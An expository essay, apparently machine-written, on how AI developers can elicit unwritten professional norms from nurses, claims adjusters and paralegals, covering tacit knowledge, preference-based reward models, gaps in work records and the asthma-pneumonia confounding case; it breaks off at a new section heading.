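# Eliciting Unwritten Professional Norms for AI Training

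## Unwritten professional norms and how models are trained on judgments

Unwritten professional norms are standards that members of an occupation apply to their own work and enforce on one another, although no document states them. Nurses, insurance claims adjusters and paralegals work under many written rules, such as protocols, policy wordings and rules of court. They also make decisions every day that no rule covers, or where the rules permit several courses of action but colleagues would respect only one. A company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model for such work can buy the manuals and license the files, but it has to get the norms from the people who hold them. Elicitation means getting experts to reveal how they judge, whether by interviewing them, observing them or asking them to decide test cases.

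### Three judgments

The following cases are invented, though each is of an ordinary kind.

A nurse on a surgical ward checks a man two days after a bowel operation. His early-warning score, a sum of points for abnormal vital signs, is 2. The hospital's protocol requires her to call a doctor at 5 and lets her call sooner if she is concerned. The man answers her questions, but he has stopped complaining about the food, his skin is a little grey and he keeps picking at the sheet. She phones the surgeon on call. The protocol, the vital signs and the time of the call are written down. The unwritten part of her judgment is what she noticed about the man and her colleagues' standard for how much concern justifies a call. On this ward, they expect a nurse to call when she thinks a patient looks wrong, and they would think she had let him down if she waited for the score to rise.

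An insurance claims adjuster reviews a family's list of belongings ruined by a burst pipe. Company guidelines call for proof of purchase on anything worth more than 300 dollars. The adjuster approves the refrigerator and the washing machine without receipts but writes back to ask about a watch. The adjuster is following an unwritten standard that a family shouldn't have to prove it owned a refrigerator. The file will contain the guideline, the list, the payment and perhaps a note that the adjuster waived documentation, but not that standard.

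A paralegal, who does legal work under a lawyer's supervision, interviews a witness to a road accident and writes a two-page memo on what he said. She then tells the lawyer in person that she doesn't believe the witness's account of the traffic light. Her firm has an unwritten norm that such doubts should be reported to the lawyer immediately and orally, because a memo may one day reach the other side.

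Each of these judgments mixes a norm with other things. The price of the refrigerator is a fact that doesn't depend on what adjusters think. Seeing that a patient has turned grey is a skill, and a nurse who lacks it is inexperienced rather than at fault. If the paralegal always interviews witnesses in the morning, that is a habit, and nobody will mind an afternoon interview. When someone departs from a norm, colleagues hold it against them, and that person can usually see why. A rough test is to tell members of the profession about a competent colleague who acted differently. Their reaction indicates a norm if they say "you don't do that" and a habit if they shrug.

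The line between skill and norm is the hardest to draw because people learn the two together. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins gives the example of a martial artist who could win a bout by smashing the opponent's head with a baseball bat. This would not be a right move, because the criteria for one belong to the group and not to the fighter.

### What people know and do not tell

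Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in practice but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi had given the argument behind that sentence four years earlier, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He distinguished focal knowledge, which is knowing a thing by attending to it, from subsidiary knowledge, which is knowing a thing by relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to riding and relies on many small muscular adjustments. She must know how to make them, since she stays upright, but she cannot say what they are. She cannot simply observe them and report, because a person who turns her whole attention to the elements of a skill can no longer perform it.

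In Polanyi's account, recognition works the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but still has to learn to recognize them in patients. People know a familiar face at a glance, but any description they give would fit millions of others. Polanyi mentions that the British police kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics so that a witness could pick out eyes and chins like the ones he remembered. The resulting composite picture was still only one clue among others.

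An experiment that Polanyi cites should worry anybody who plans to interview experts. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. A person can therefore reliably tell things apart and give a sincere but false account of how. Recognizing nonsense syllables is very different from hospital work, and the experiment does not establish how often professionals err in this way. It shows only that a confident explanation may be wrong.

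Polanyi wrote that motion studies identify some of the acts in a skill, and that taking a performance apart deepens understanding if the learner then puts it back together. But instruction cannot convey the whole skill, because the teacher points at examples and the pupil has to work out for himself what they are examples of.

Some of what experts leave unsaid can apparently still be put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studied how tutors respond to schoolchildren's mistakes in mathematics. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and written a three-step guide to responding. Cho and colleagues had a language model write another guide from examples of novices' and experts' responses. Novices given the model's guide came closer to the experts' scores than novices given the interview-based guide.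 Cho and colleagues take this to reaffirm Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell, and the result does suggest that the experts had told less than they knew. But because the model's guide consists of words, the result counts against the strong reading of that claim, that the remaining knowledge cannot be put into words at all. The comparison also used only one interview-based guide, and better questioning might have narrowed the difference.

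Collins offers a way to sort the cases. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stands in the way of telling it:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody put in the effort. It is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins puts it: someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the listener needs to know. The second situation he calls "mismatched saliences".
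- Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do without their owners being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that people could make it explicit in principle.
- Collective tacit knowledge rests on the shared life of a social group. Nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though Collins allows that some future science of the social might.

His example of the collective kind is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but they can't judge how far a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable, which is very close to a professional norm.

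All three kinds usually occur together, and they feel alike to someone who lacks them, because people acquire each by spending time with someone who has it. For example, a group at Moscow State University measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating after someone sets it ringing. Western laboratories failed to repeat the measurement for some twenty years, until the summer of 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes part of the failure to missing tacit knowledge.

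### Four reasons a norm goes unrecorded

These distinctions give four reasons why the norms that the nurse, the adjuster and the paralegal follow never get written in the file. The relational kind counts as two reasons because norms omitted as obvious need quite different handling from norms omitted on purpose.

Some norms seem too obvious to insiders to write down. For example, no adjuster records that households own refrigerators. Collins says this sort of knowledge comes out easily, "at least a bit at a time". But somebody who does not share the assumption has to ask, and an expert who has answered one naive question cannot see what the next should be. Interviewers from outside the trade can help, as can the mistakes of new recruits. Asking experts to list their norms works badly because they will leave out the obvious ones.

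Other norms are hard to put into words. The nurse can report that her patient was grey and not himself, but that description would fit many other patients on the ward. For such norms, it is better to collect judgments before reasons. The interviewer shows the expert cases, or watches her decide real ones, and only then asks why. Polanyi's example of the subjects given electric shocks is a good reason to treat her explanation as a hypothesis and check it against her choices.

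A norm may also depend on local context. How worried a nurse must be before she rings at three in the morning varies with the ward, the surgeon and the number of free intensive care beds. The closest concept is Collins's collective knowledge, though it fits only loosely. A ward could write down its convention about night calls, but not how its nurses would extend it to a case nobody had thought of. Elicitation therefore needs judgments from several people in the same workplace, then from people in other workplaces, with the setting recorded for each judgment. Without that record, one hospital's custom would appear in the training data as a general standard of nursing.

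Finally, people avoid writing some norms down. The paralegal's reason is legal prudence, and other reasons are tact and fear of blame. Some norms stay unwritten because they are improper, which raises the separate question of whether anyone should teach them to a model. Collecting more records does not help, because the people who write the records leave these norms out. It helps to keep answers confidential and to ask what people in the job generally do, rather than what the speaker did last week.

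Collins (2001) describes how knowledge that nobody can yet put into words can also spread through a scientific community by social contact, remaining tacit as it spreads, much as a language does. Training a model on expert judgments is an attempt at something similar, but with far less contact between the model and the experts.

### From judgments to a trained model

A large language model generates text piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing writing and mostly use expert judgment afterwards.

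The simplest way to train a model on an expert's judgment is by demonstration. The expert writes the response she would want to see, and the developer adjusts the model to make that response more probable. Demonstrations are expensive because experts write slowly, and each one shows a good answer without showing what would be wrong with other answers.

In a pairwise comparison, the expert reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one, producing a record called preference data. Choosing a response takes less time than writing one, and the expert doesn't have to explain the choice. The police slide file also relied on people's ability to recognize things they can't describe, such as the shape of a suspect's chin.

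No expert can compare everything a model might write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for her. It takes a request and a response and returns a number, r. To connect these numbers with her choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

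The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the surgical ward example, the request includes a full description of the patient, including his grey skin, and the question of what to do. Response A is to telephone the surgeon now. Response B is to repeat the observations in an hour, because his score is below the threshold. Suppose the reward model starts with r(A) = 0.4 and r(B) = 0.9. The difference is −0.5, which gives A a 38% chance of winning a comparison. Ten nurses then compare the two responses, and eight choose A. For this pair alone, the best fit is a predicted probability of 0.8, which requires r(A) to exceed r(B) by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Training might move the scores to r(A)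 = 1.34 and r(B) = −0.05.

The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would change none of them. If the nurses split five against five, the fitted difference is zero, whether every nurse found the choice a toss-up or two groups of nurses are certain of opposite norms. A profession would want to distinguish these two situations, but the difference in scores doesn't.

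The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving far from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score. Suppose the model could give only answers A and B, and gave A 30% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 7. If A scores 1.39 higher than B and β = 1, the odds are multiplied by 4 and the model now gives A 63% of the time. With β = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 16 and it gives A 87% of the time. The same eight votes out of ten therefore lead to noticeably different behavior depending on β, which the nurses did not choose.

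The nurses never had to state the norm, which makes comparisons well suited to knowledge that people cannot put into words. But comparisons only work if the request includes the cue, meaning the feature of the situation that the expert notices and acts on, and if the two responses differ on the norm in question. Had the request listed only the vital signs, nurses could have relied only on the score, and many would reasonably have chosen B. If A is merely longer and more polite than B, the model learns from a vote for A to be longer and more polite. Developers can instead have responses scored against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, but then somebody has to put the norm into words.

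### What developers now ask of models

In 2026, two leading developers revised the documents that describe how their models should behave, and both put more weight on judgment. OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October. It aims for its models to use "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", without departing from what people intend or slipping out of their control, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five values that now organise the Spec is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

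The Model Spec's reasoning shows why professional norms are useful here. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally and so fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate. It warns equally against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and substitutes its own judgment for theirs. A good professional avoids both faults partly because she also considers what her colleagues would accept. But a developer who instructs a model to follow relevant professional norms still has to find out what those norms are.

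Anthropic made a comparable change in the constitution it published for its Claude models. The previous version was a list of standalone principles. The new one explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, so that models learn "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". It keeps fixed prohibitions for some especially high-stakes conduct. Anthropic may add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and it notes that these often reflect detailed knowledge or context that Claude does not have by default. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, which is much cheaper than paying nurses to compare answers. But these rankings cannot reflect a norm that is missing from both the constitution and everything else the model has learned from.

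Mowshowitz argues that many of the examples added to the new Model Spec have overdetermined answers, and so fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. His complaint applies to training examples generally. On the surgical ward, if the patient is grey and his score is 7, the protocol and the nurses' norm both require a call, so a model can get the answer right from the protocol alone. The norm changes the answer only when he is grey and his score is 2.

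## What nursing, claims and legal records leave out

A model can learn when nurses on the surgical ward expect a call only if somebody has recorded that the patient looked grey. A developer's first step is therefore to find out how much of what practitioners act on is already in the records of the job. Most of these records are digital traces, which are anything that work leaves in a computer system, such as chart entries, file notes, emails or logs. People make them for particular readers, whose needs explain much of what is missing.

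### Good reasons for bad records

The best-known study of the problem began as an attempt to use records as data. Garfinkel (2000), in *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of a 1967 chapter, describes how his group tried to learn what criteria a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles used to choose its patients. The group planned to follow applicants through intake, examination and treatment and count those who dropped out at each stage, taking most of the information from the patients' folders. They had expected a closely supervised team to be able to do this, but they had to use sociology graduates as coders and let them draw inferences.

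Across 661 cases, the coders could nearly always find the patient's sex and the name of the clinician who held the intake interview. They found nothing about the patient's motivation for therapy in 32% of cases, and they could read it directly from the folder in only 28%. They gave up on other items, including the type of treatment recommended and the reasons for ending it. However, when the clinic had turned an applicant away, the coders could usually find out why.

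Garfinkel calls such gaps "normal, natural troubles" because they arise when staff do their jobs properly by the clinic's standards. Recording each extra item takes time, and staff cannot know who will later use the information, or against whom. A clinician filling in a form may also know that neither "yes" nor "no" is true of a patient. A note in the margin would help, but she would then have to write the researcher similar notes on many other items and patients. So she follows the form and distorts the case because she wants to be useful.

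He then contrasts two ways of reading a folder. The first treats it like a record of instalment payments, from which anyone who knows the conventions can work out the same balance. Read this way, the clinic's folders were so poor that the group wondered why staff took such trouble over them. The second treats it as material staff could later use to show, if asked, that the clinic and the patient had dealt with each other properly, which explained the trouble they took. A clinician reading a folder for this purpose fills the gaps with what she knows about the patient, the colleagues who wrote the entries and how the clinic worked at the time, but a model reading the same folder has none of that knowledge.

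Garfinkel claims only that this use takes priority when staff decide what to keep, not that they usually read folders this way. It is an interpretation of one clinic's files, and he did not test it against another. But later guidance to clinicians fits it well. According to APsA's *Bulletin 2* (2022), written for American psychoanalysts, liability insurers urge clinicians to keep records that show appropriate care, and warn that a missing record may itself count as evidence of negligence. The psychologist Ginsberg, in a letter that cites Garfinkel, adds that payers also read the records and that their demands for data distort what clinicians write.

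Nurses also write notes for each other, but hospitals tend not to keep them. Ngin (1994), in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, observed nurses at three American university hospitals and held focus groups with them. The nurses said they wrote the official record mainly to satisfy regulators and lawyers. For their own work they relied on the Kardex, a folder of index cards with entries such as "is hard of hearing" or "tends to pull at IV site". They wrote most of it in pencil and erased what was out of date. Each nurse also carried a worksheet during the shift and threw it away after handing over to the next nurse.

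A nurse who wanted to know what had happened while she was away usually asked the colleague who had cared for the patient, and read the chart later, if at all. Ngin also found an unwritten norm about the records themselves. Some nurses knew of doctors who would deny having given a spoken order if it turned out badly. Nurses on some units therefore insisted on written orders, while others made exceptions when a patient was critically ill or the doctor was known for standing by his spoken orders. The signed order in the chart would not show that anyone had considered the doctor's reputation.

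Computers have since replaced many of these paper records, but the mismatch remains. In interviews for *Shift-to-Shift Information Transfer* (2025), nurses said their electronic handover form was overloaded with data of little immediate value. *Impact of Home Care Admission Nurses' Goals on Electronic Health Record Documentation*, by Yang, Bass and colleagues, reports that home care nurses make their own memory aids so that they can finish charting after they leave the patient's house.

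### Charted care and observed care

To measure what a chart omits, researchers need a second account of the same care. For *If it is not recorded, it has not been done!* (2010), De Marinis, Piredda and colleagues observed the care of 21 consecutive patients in an Italian hospital before and after major abdominal surgery. They watched the day shifts of each patient's first six days, checked their observations in short interviews with the nurses, and then audited the nursing records.

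Only 40% of the observed surgical nursing activities were in the records. The records included 47% of technical interventions but only 3% of educational activities, such as teaching a patient. They matched the care less closely on busy days. A developer with only these charts would conclude that surgical nurses hardly ever explain anything to patients.

Vanthienen, Martin and Depaire (2026), in *Investigating the (mis)match between electronic health records and actual nursing work*, followed one nurse per shift on the urology and neurology wards of a Belgian hospital, for almost 120 hours in total. They logged 1,435 interventions and 393 entries in the electronic record. Comparing these counts directly would exaggerate how much work goes unrecorded, because a single entry can cover several interventions, and nurses entered some of their colleagues' work. A nurse who reviewed the list of 59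 intervention types said that 12 never reach the record. These include keeping the patient's surroundings safe, which the observer had seen 79 times, and teaching colleagues.

Vanthienen and colleagues also compared when nurses did the work with when they recorded it. They could link 313 entries to a particular intervention, and nurses had made only 23% of those entries as they did the work. Most of the others were within ten minutes of it. When the researchers added likely links for entries that covered many tasks at once, 46% were more than ten minutes off. Nurses recorded about three quarters of medication administrations before giving the drug. The order of the entries is therefore a poor guide to what a nurse did first and what she did in response. The study covered a single hospital, and nurses may chart more conscientiously with an observer beside them, in which case the real mismatch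 is larger.

Records also describe work that observers did not see. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, had 12 observers follow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient encounters. Observation or audio corroborated 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the physicians had charted as reviewed, and 53.2% of the body systems they had charted as examined. An observer can miss a glance at a patient's skin, so not all of the uncorroborated entries were invented. But American payment rules at the time rewarded physicians for documenting more systems, and the padding is consistent with that incentive.

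A machine-generated log is not necessarily more reliable. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel and colleagues studied systems in which a nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the drug, so a computer can check that they match. They shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five and analysed logs of overridden alerts. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts, scanners and door frames, and some carried several patients' scanned drugs on one cart. The causes included smudged labels, chewed wristbands, dying batteries and emergencies.

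Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications they charted, and the log records those overrides. But it doesn't distinguish a scan of a barcode on a door frame from a scan of a wristband. Nurses on a ward will have views about when a colleague may reasonably scan the door frame, for example when the patient is asleep, and when doing so is reckless. That unwritten norm can't be learned from the log.

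All these studies compare actions. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review of 15 reports that compared records and other indirect measures with direct ones, found that every study used a checklist of discrete yes-or-no actions, such as taking a patient's blood pressure. An observer with a checklist can record that a nurse looked at a wound, but neither the checklist nor the chart shows what she saw in it or what she decided not to do about it. The 40% in the Italian study therefore doesn't measure how many of the nurses' judgments reached the record. That proportion is probably lower, since even the written notes can be uniform. The nursing notes in a Korean study of gallbladder surgery, *Analysis of nursing notes and mapping of nursing surveillance activities* (2025), consisted mostly of similar statements, with very little free text about the individual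 patient.

Nurses have tried to fix this by naming more of their work. The Nursing Interventions Classification, which Vanthienen and colleagues used to code their observations, is a standard list of what nurses do, sorted into domains, classes and interventions. *Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, examines how nursing researchers at the University of Iowa built it. The list has entries for humour and spiritual support, which hospitals had never counted as work. But Bowker and Star argued that once managers can see a task, they can also time it, cost it and prescribe it, so the designers had reason to leave some of the detail to nurses' discretion.

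The classification also records limited detail. "Wound Care" is the same intervention whether the nurse found the wound reassuring or alarming. Even work that has a category can go unrecorded. The classification has a category for safety work, so the Belgian observers could code it 79 times, but the hospital's own system recorded none of it.

### Claims files

The adjuster who didn't ask for a receipt for the refrigerator followed a norm of her trade instead of a company guideline. The American sociologist H. Laurence Ross studied how adjusters settled injury claims after car accidents for *Settled Out of Court* (1970), and found that they did something similar with the law.

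Under negligence law, fault depends on whether each driver took reasonable care in the circumstances. Adjusters had many files to close, so they seldom investigated that and looked instead for a traffic violation or a familiar type of collision. If one car had run into the back of another, they blamed the driver behind. Most American states then barred any payment to a claimant who was even partly to blame, but adjusters often paid such people a reduced sum. The law sets no amount for pain and suffering, and adjusters commonly multiplied the medical bills by a customary factor. Ross concluded that the law in action was simpler and more generous than the law in books, but also less equal, because claimants with lawyers did better. Most states have since changed the rule on partial blame, so his account helps explain how such norms work but is not a guide to what adjusters do today.

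A statistician could recover some of these norms from files. With enough cases, they could estimate the customary factor, since the files contain both the bills and the payment. The discount for partial blame would be much harder to estimate, because a low payment might reflect shared fault, a doubtful injury or a claimant who needed money quickly, and the statistician couldn't tell which from the sum alone.

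Adjusters also write with litigation in mind. If a claimant sues an American insurer for handling a claim in bad faith, the claimant's lawyers can usually obtain much of the file. Insurers therefore train adjusters to record facts, dates and policy clauses, and to keep speculation and remarks about the claimant out of their notes. The adjuster who wondered about the watch would write that she had requested proof of purchase. This evidence about training is weaker than watching the work and then reading the notes, as the researchers did on the wards. It would be a mistake to apply the hospital percentages to claims.

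### Time entries, documents and privilege

Law firms that bill by the hour commonly record time in six-minute units, with a short description of the work for the client. The paralegal's afternoon might appear as "interview witness; draft memorandum, 1.8 hours". She also spent a minute or two telling the lawyer that she didn't believe the witness. She might enter this as a conference, or leave it out because some clients refuse to pay for conversations between staff. Either way, the time record doesn't show what she said.

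A law firm's document system stores the memorandum, perhaps its earlier versions, and the name of everyone who opened it. The earlier versions can show that someone deleted a sentence, but not whether they deleted it because it was wrong or because it was true and dangerous to have in writing.

Legal protection for confidential papers keeps still more out of any dataset. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, and a separate doctrine protects material a legal team prepares for litigation. A firm that passed such papers to an AI developer could lose the protection and breach its duty to the client. The files it can most easily share are already public, such as court filings, and these reveal the least about the judgments of the people who prepared them.

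Courts have long understood that access to papers affects what people write. *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) arose after a tugboat sank and the owners' lawyer interviewed the survivors. The other side demanded the witnesses' statements and an account of anything they had told him orally. The US Supreme Court refused to order this, reasoning that if lawyers had to hand over such material on demand, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". The protection has exceptions, so a firm might still prefer that a paralegal raise doubts aloud rather than in writing.

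### Five kinds of omission

The material missing from the three occupations' records falls into five kinds. The examples below extend the invented cases of the nurse, the adjuster and the paralegal.

| Kind of omission | Nurse | Adjuster | Paralegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual cue | The patient's skin is grey and he picks at the sheet | The claimant hesitates when asked about the watch | The witness glances at his friend before answering |
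| Option considered and rejected | Repeating the observations in an hour | Asking for a receipt for the washing machine | Interviewing the witness again |
| Spoken exchange | What she told the surgeon and what he asked | A supervisor's advice to settle | Her doubts about the traffic light |
| Reason | He has changed since the morning | A family should not have to prove it owned a refrigerator | A memo may reach the other side |
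| Action not taken | Not calling about another patient with the same score | Not asking the neighbours whether the pipe burst | Not writing the doubts down |

An option counts as rejected only if the practitioner considered it. The last row also includes things she never considered doing because nobody competent does them. Many of the norms that insiders find too obvious to mention concern such omissions, and records capture these norms least well. When a chart has no entry for a call, the nurse may have decided against calling, never considered it, or called without charting it. The Italian figures show how risky it is to assume that she did nothing.

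### Recording the conversation

Audio or video recordings would preserve many of the spoken exchanges. *Advancing methodological guidance for audio- and video-based observational studies of communication* (2026) argues for recording in nursing research because recordings capture things that participants may not have noticed or may not recall in an interview, and because researchers can replay them.

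Speech seems to add information. A team at Columbia Nursing recorded 126 encounters between home care nurses and 47 patients, and added features of the conversations to models that predict which patients will need emergency or hospital care. The models improved by 26%, according to Daily Nurse. Only eight of the patients needed such care, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The models also predicted what happened to patients, not how a good nurse would have judged them.

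It is harder to establish whether people speak differently when they are being recorded. Several patients in a 2022 pilot, *Audio Recording Patient-Nurse Verbal Communications in Home Health Care Settings*, said they had forgotten about the device. In *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients* (2026), patients said recorded visits were like any other, and clinicians also reported forgetting that they were recording. These reports come from people who had agreed to take part and who may not have noticed that they were speaking more carefully. They also don't cover talk between colleagues. If the law office were recorded, the paralegal and the lawyer would probably talk in the corridor instead.

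Ambient note-taking software transcribes a conversation and uses a language model to draft the record from the transcript. The home care studies tested recordings, not these drafts, so they are not evidence that the software narrows the gap. It will probably close only part of the gap, because the draft has the same readers as the old note, and a good draft for those readers will leave out much of what was said. If the software fills in fixed fields, those fields will also limit what it can record. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Nurses and Nursing Care* (2026), a review of research in low- and middle-income countries, cites studies in which rigid record structures failed to capture changes in critically ill patients.

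Software that works from sound also misses what the nurse sees but doesn't mention. She has to describe the grey skin aloud, in front of the patient, to get it into the chart, and she may soften it or wait until she is outside. A developer who wants to learn norms should therefore ask for permission to use the recording, and treat the finished note as another document written for a reader.

### Auditing a set of records

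Hospitals already audit nursing records, usually against a documentation standard. For example, *Assessment of quality in psychiatric nursing documentation* found the recommended stages of documentation in 71% of records and complete admission reports in only 10%. A perfect score would have shown only that nurses had written everything the standard requires. An audit for training data has to start from the decision instead, and identify what a competent outsider would need to reach it.

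1. Choose one recurring decision, such as whether to call the surgeon about a patient with a low warning score. Sample cases in which the practitioner acted and cases in which she could have acted and did not. The second group leaves no entry of its own, so draw it from the list of patients and not from the log of calls.
2. Within a few days, give each practitioner her own record of the case. Ask her to mark every point at which she saw, heard, considered or knew something that is not there. Let her finish before prompting her with the five kinds of omission, since prompts can produce answers.
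3. For each omission, ask whether someone without that information could have reached the same decision and, to tell norms from habits, what colleagues would think of a nurse who ignored it.
4. Have two people sort the omissions independently into the five kinds, under a rule that each gets one label. A colleague's remark that the patient "isn't right" is a spoken exchange, even though it reports a cue.
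5. Check some of the cases against a recording or an observer's notes.

The last step matters because annotations are themselves recollections. A nurse who knows that the patient later deteriorated may remember him as greyer than he was, and Polanyi's subjects sincerely named the wrong syllables. *Lost in transcription* (2025) shows one way of checking. Researchers in Australia filmed 135 surgical ward rounds with a small camera, transcribed them and compared the transcripts with the case notes to find omissions and errors.

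In claims and legal work, annotating the files also puts in writing what people had avoided recording. An organisation should take legal advice before it begins, use closed cases and keep the annotations separate from the original files. If its lawyers object, practitioners can annotate a constructed file that resembles a real one, although the exercise then no longer measures the real records.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer audits 40 decisions on a surgical ward. All the patients had warning scores between 2 and 4. In 20 cases the nurse called the surgeon and in 20 she did not. The nurses mark 110 omissions, or 2.75 per case:

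| Kind of omission | Omissions | Needed to reach the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual cue | 38 | 24 |
| Spoken exchange | 29 | 11 |
| Reason | 22 | 9 |
| Option considered and rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Action not taken | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 110 | 50 |

At least one necessary item is missing in 17 of the 20 calls and 9 of the 20 non-calls. That is 26 of the 40 cases, or 65%, but this isn't the rate for the ward, because the developer chose equal numbers of calls and non-calls. If nurses make a call for about one in ten patients with such scores, the estimate for the ward is 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 45%, or 49%. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 non-calls, the 95% confidence interval around the 45% runs from about 26% to 66%.

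The right-hand column is more useful for deciding what to do next. Nearly half of the necessary omissions are things nurses saw, so buying another ten thousand charts from this ward would add very few of them. The developer would do better to pay nurses to describe patients while the details are fresh, and to ask the ward for permission to record handovers. The count for actions not taken may be too low, since nurses are unlikely to mark the absence of an action they never thought of taking. A nurse from another hospital might notice more in the same 40 records.

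## What models can and cannot learn from work records

Some gaps in a record let a model learn how often professionals act but not in which cases. Suppose a ward has 100 charts with identical wording and a warning score of 2, and the nurse called the surgeon in 10 of these cases. Eight of those 10 patients had turned grey, as had 2 of the 90 patients about whom nobody called. Someone who knew which patients were grey could guess the nurse's decision correctly in 96 cases. The charts do not mention skin, so a model trained on them can do no better than give every patient a 10% chance of a call. If it has to choose, it will always predict no call, which is right in 90 cases but wrong in all 10 where the nurse acted. Another thousand charts of the same kind would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not help the model tell the cases apart.

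Other gaps reverse what a model should have learned. The best-known example is about thirty years old and comes from hospital data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Hospitals would admit patients with a high predicted risk of dying and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, but the project chose logistic regression, an older statistical method, for use on real patients. On one dataset, the neural networks had a 0.86 chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

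*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. The project had also tried a method that produces readable rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. According to a talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took this to the doctors at their next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than average. Caruana's later slides, *Transparent ML* (2017), add that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner.

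The dataset that Caruana and colleagues analyzed covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. It describes each patient by 46 features, including age, blood pressure and asthma, but does not record intensive care. A model trained on it can therefore learn that asthma is associated with survival, but not that intensive care explains the association.

An invented example shows how this becomes dangerous. Suppose 95% of asthmatic patients get intensive care and 5% of them die, while 25% of the rest die. The death rate for all asthmatics is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25%, or 6%. If 11% of other patients die, the model is correct that asthmatics do better under the care they now receive. But a hospital deciding whether to send an asthmatic home needs the death rate without intensive care, which is 25%. If it relied on the 6% rate and sent 1,000 asthmatics home, about 250 would die instead of the expected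 60, assuming they fared like the few who miss intensive care today.

Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as correct for an insurer estimating risk, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Testing it on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care, and a larger dataset would not reveal it either. Researchers could measure asthmatics' risk without that care by sending some home at random, but Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

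Once the researchers knew about asthma, they could have corrected the neural networks, but they rejected them because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the networks would recommend sending them home too. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found reason for this worry using a model that adds up a separate, readable curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. The model again scored asthma as lowering risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed the last two patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause.

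Two of the other curves bear on unwritten norms. For 91% of patients the heart rate was entered as zero, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently people considered any rate in that range normal and not worth entering. The curve for age rises suddenly at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that practitioners may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realizing it, but say the jump may also be an artifact. In the 2022 slides, Caruana advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects". A developer can treat such a jump as a sign of a possible norm, but has to ask practitioners whether one exists.

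### Blood tests at four in the morning

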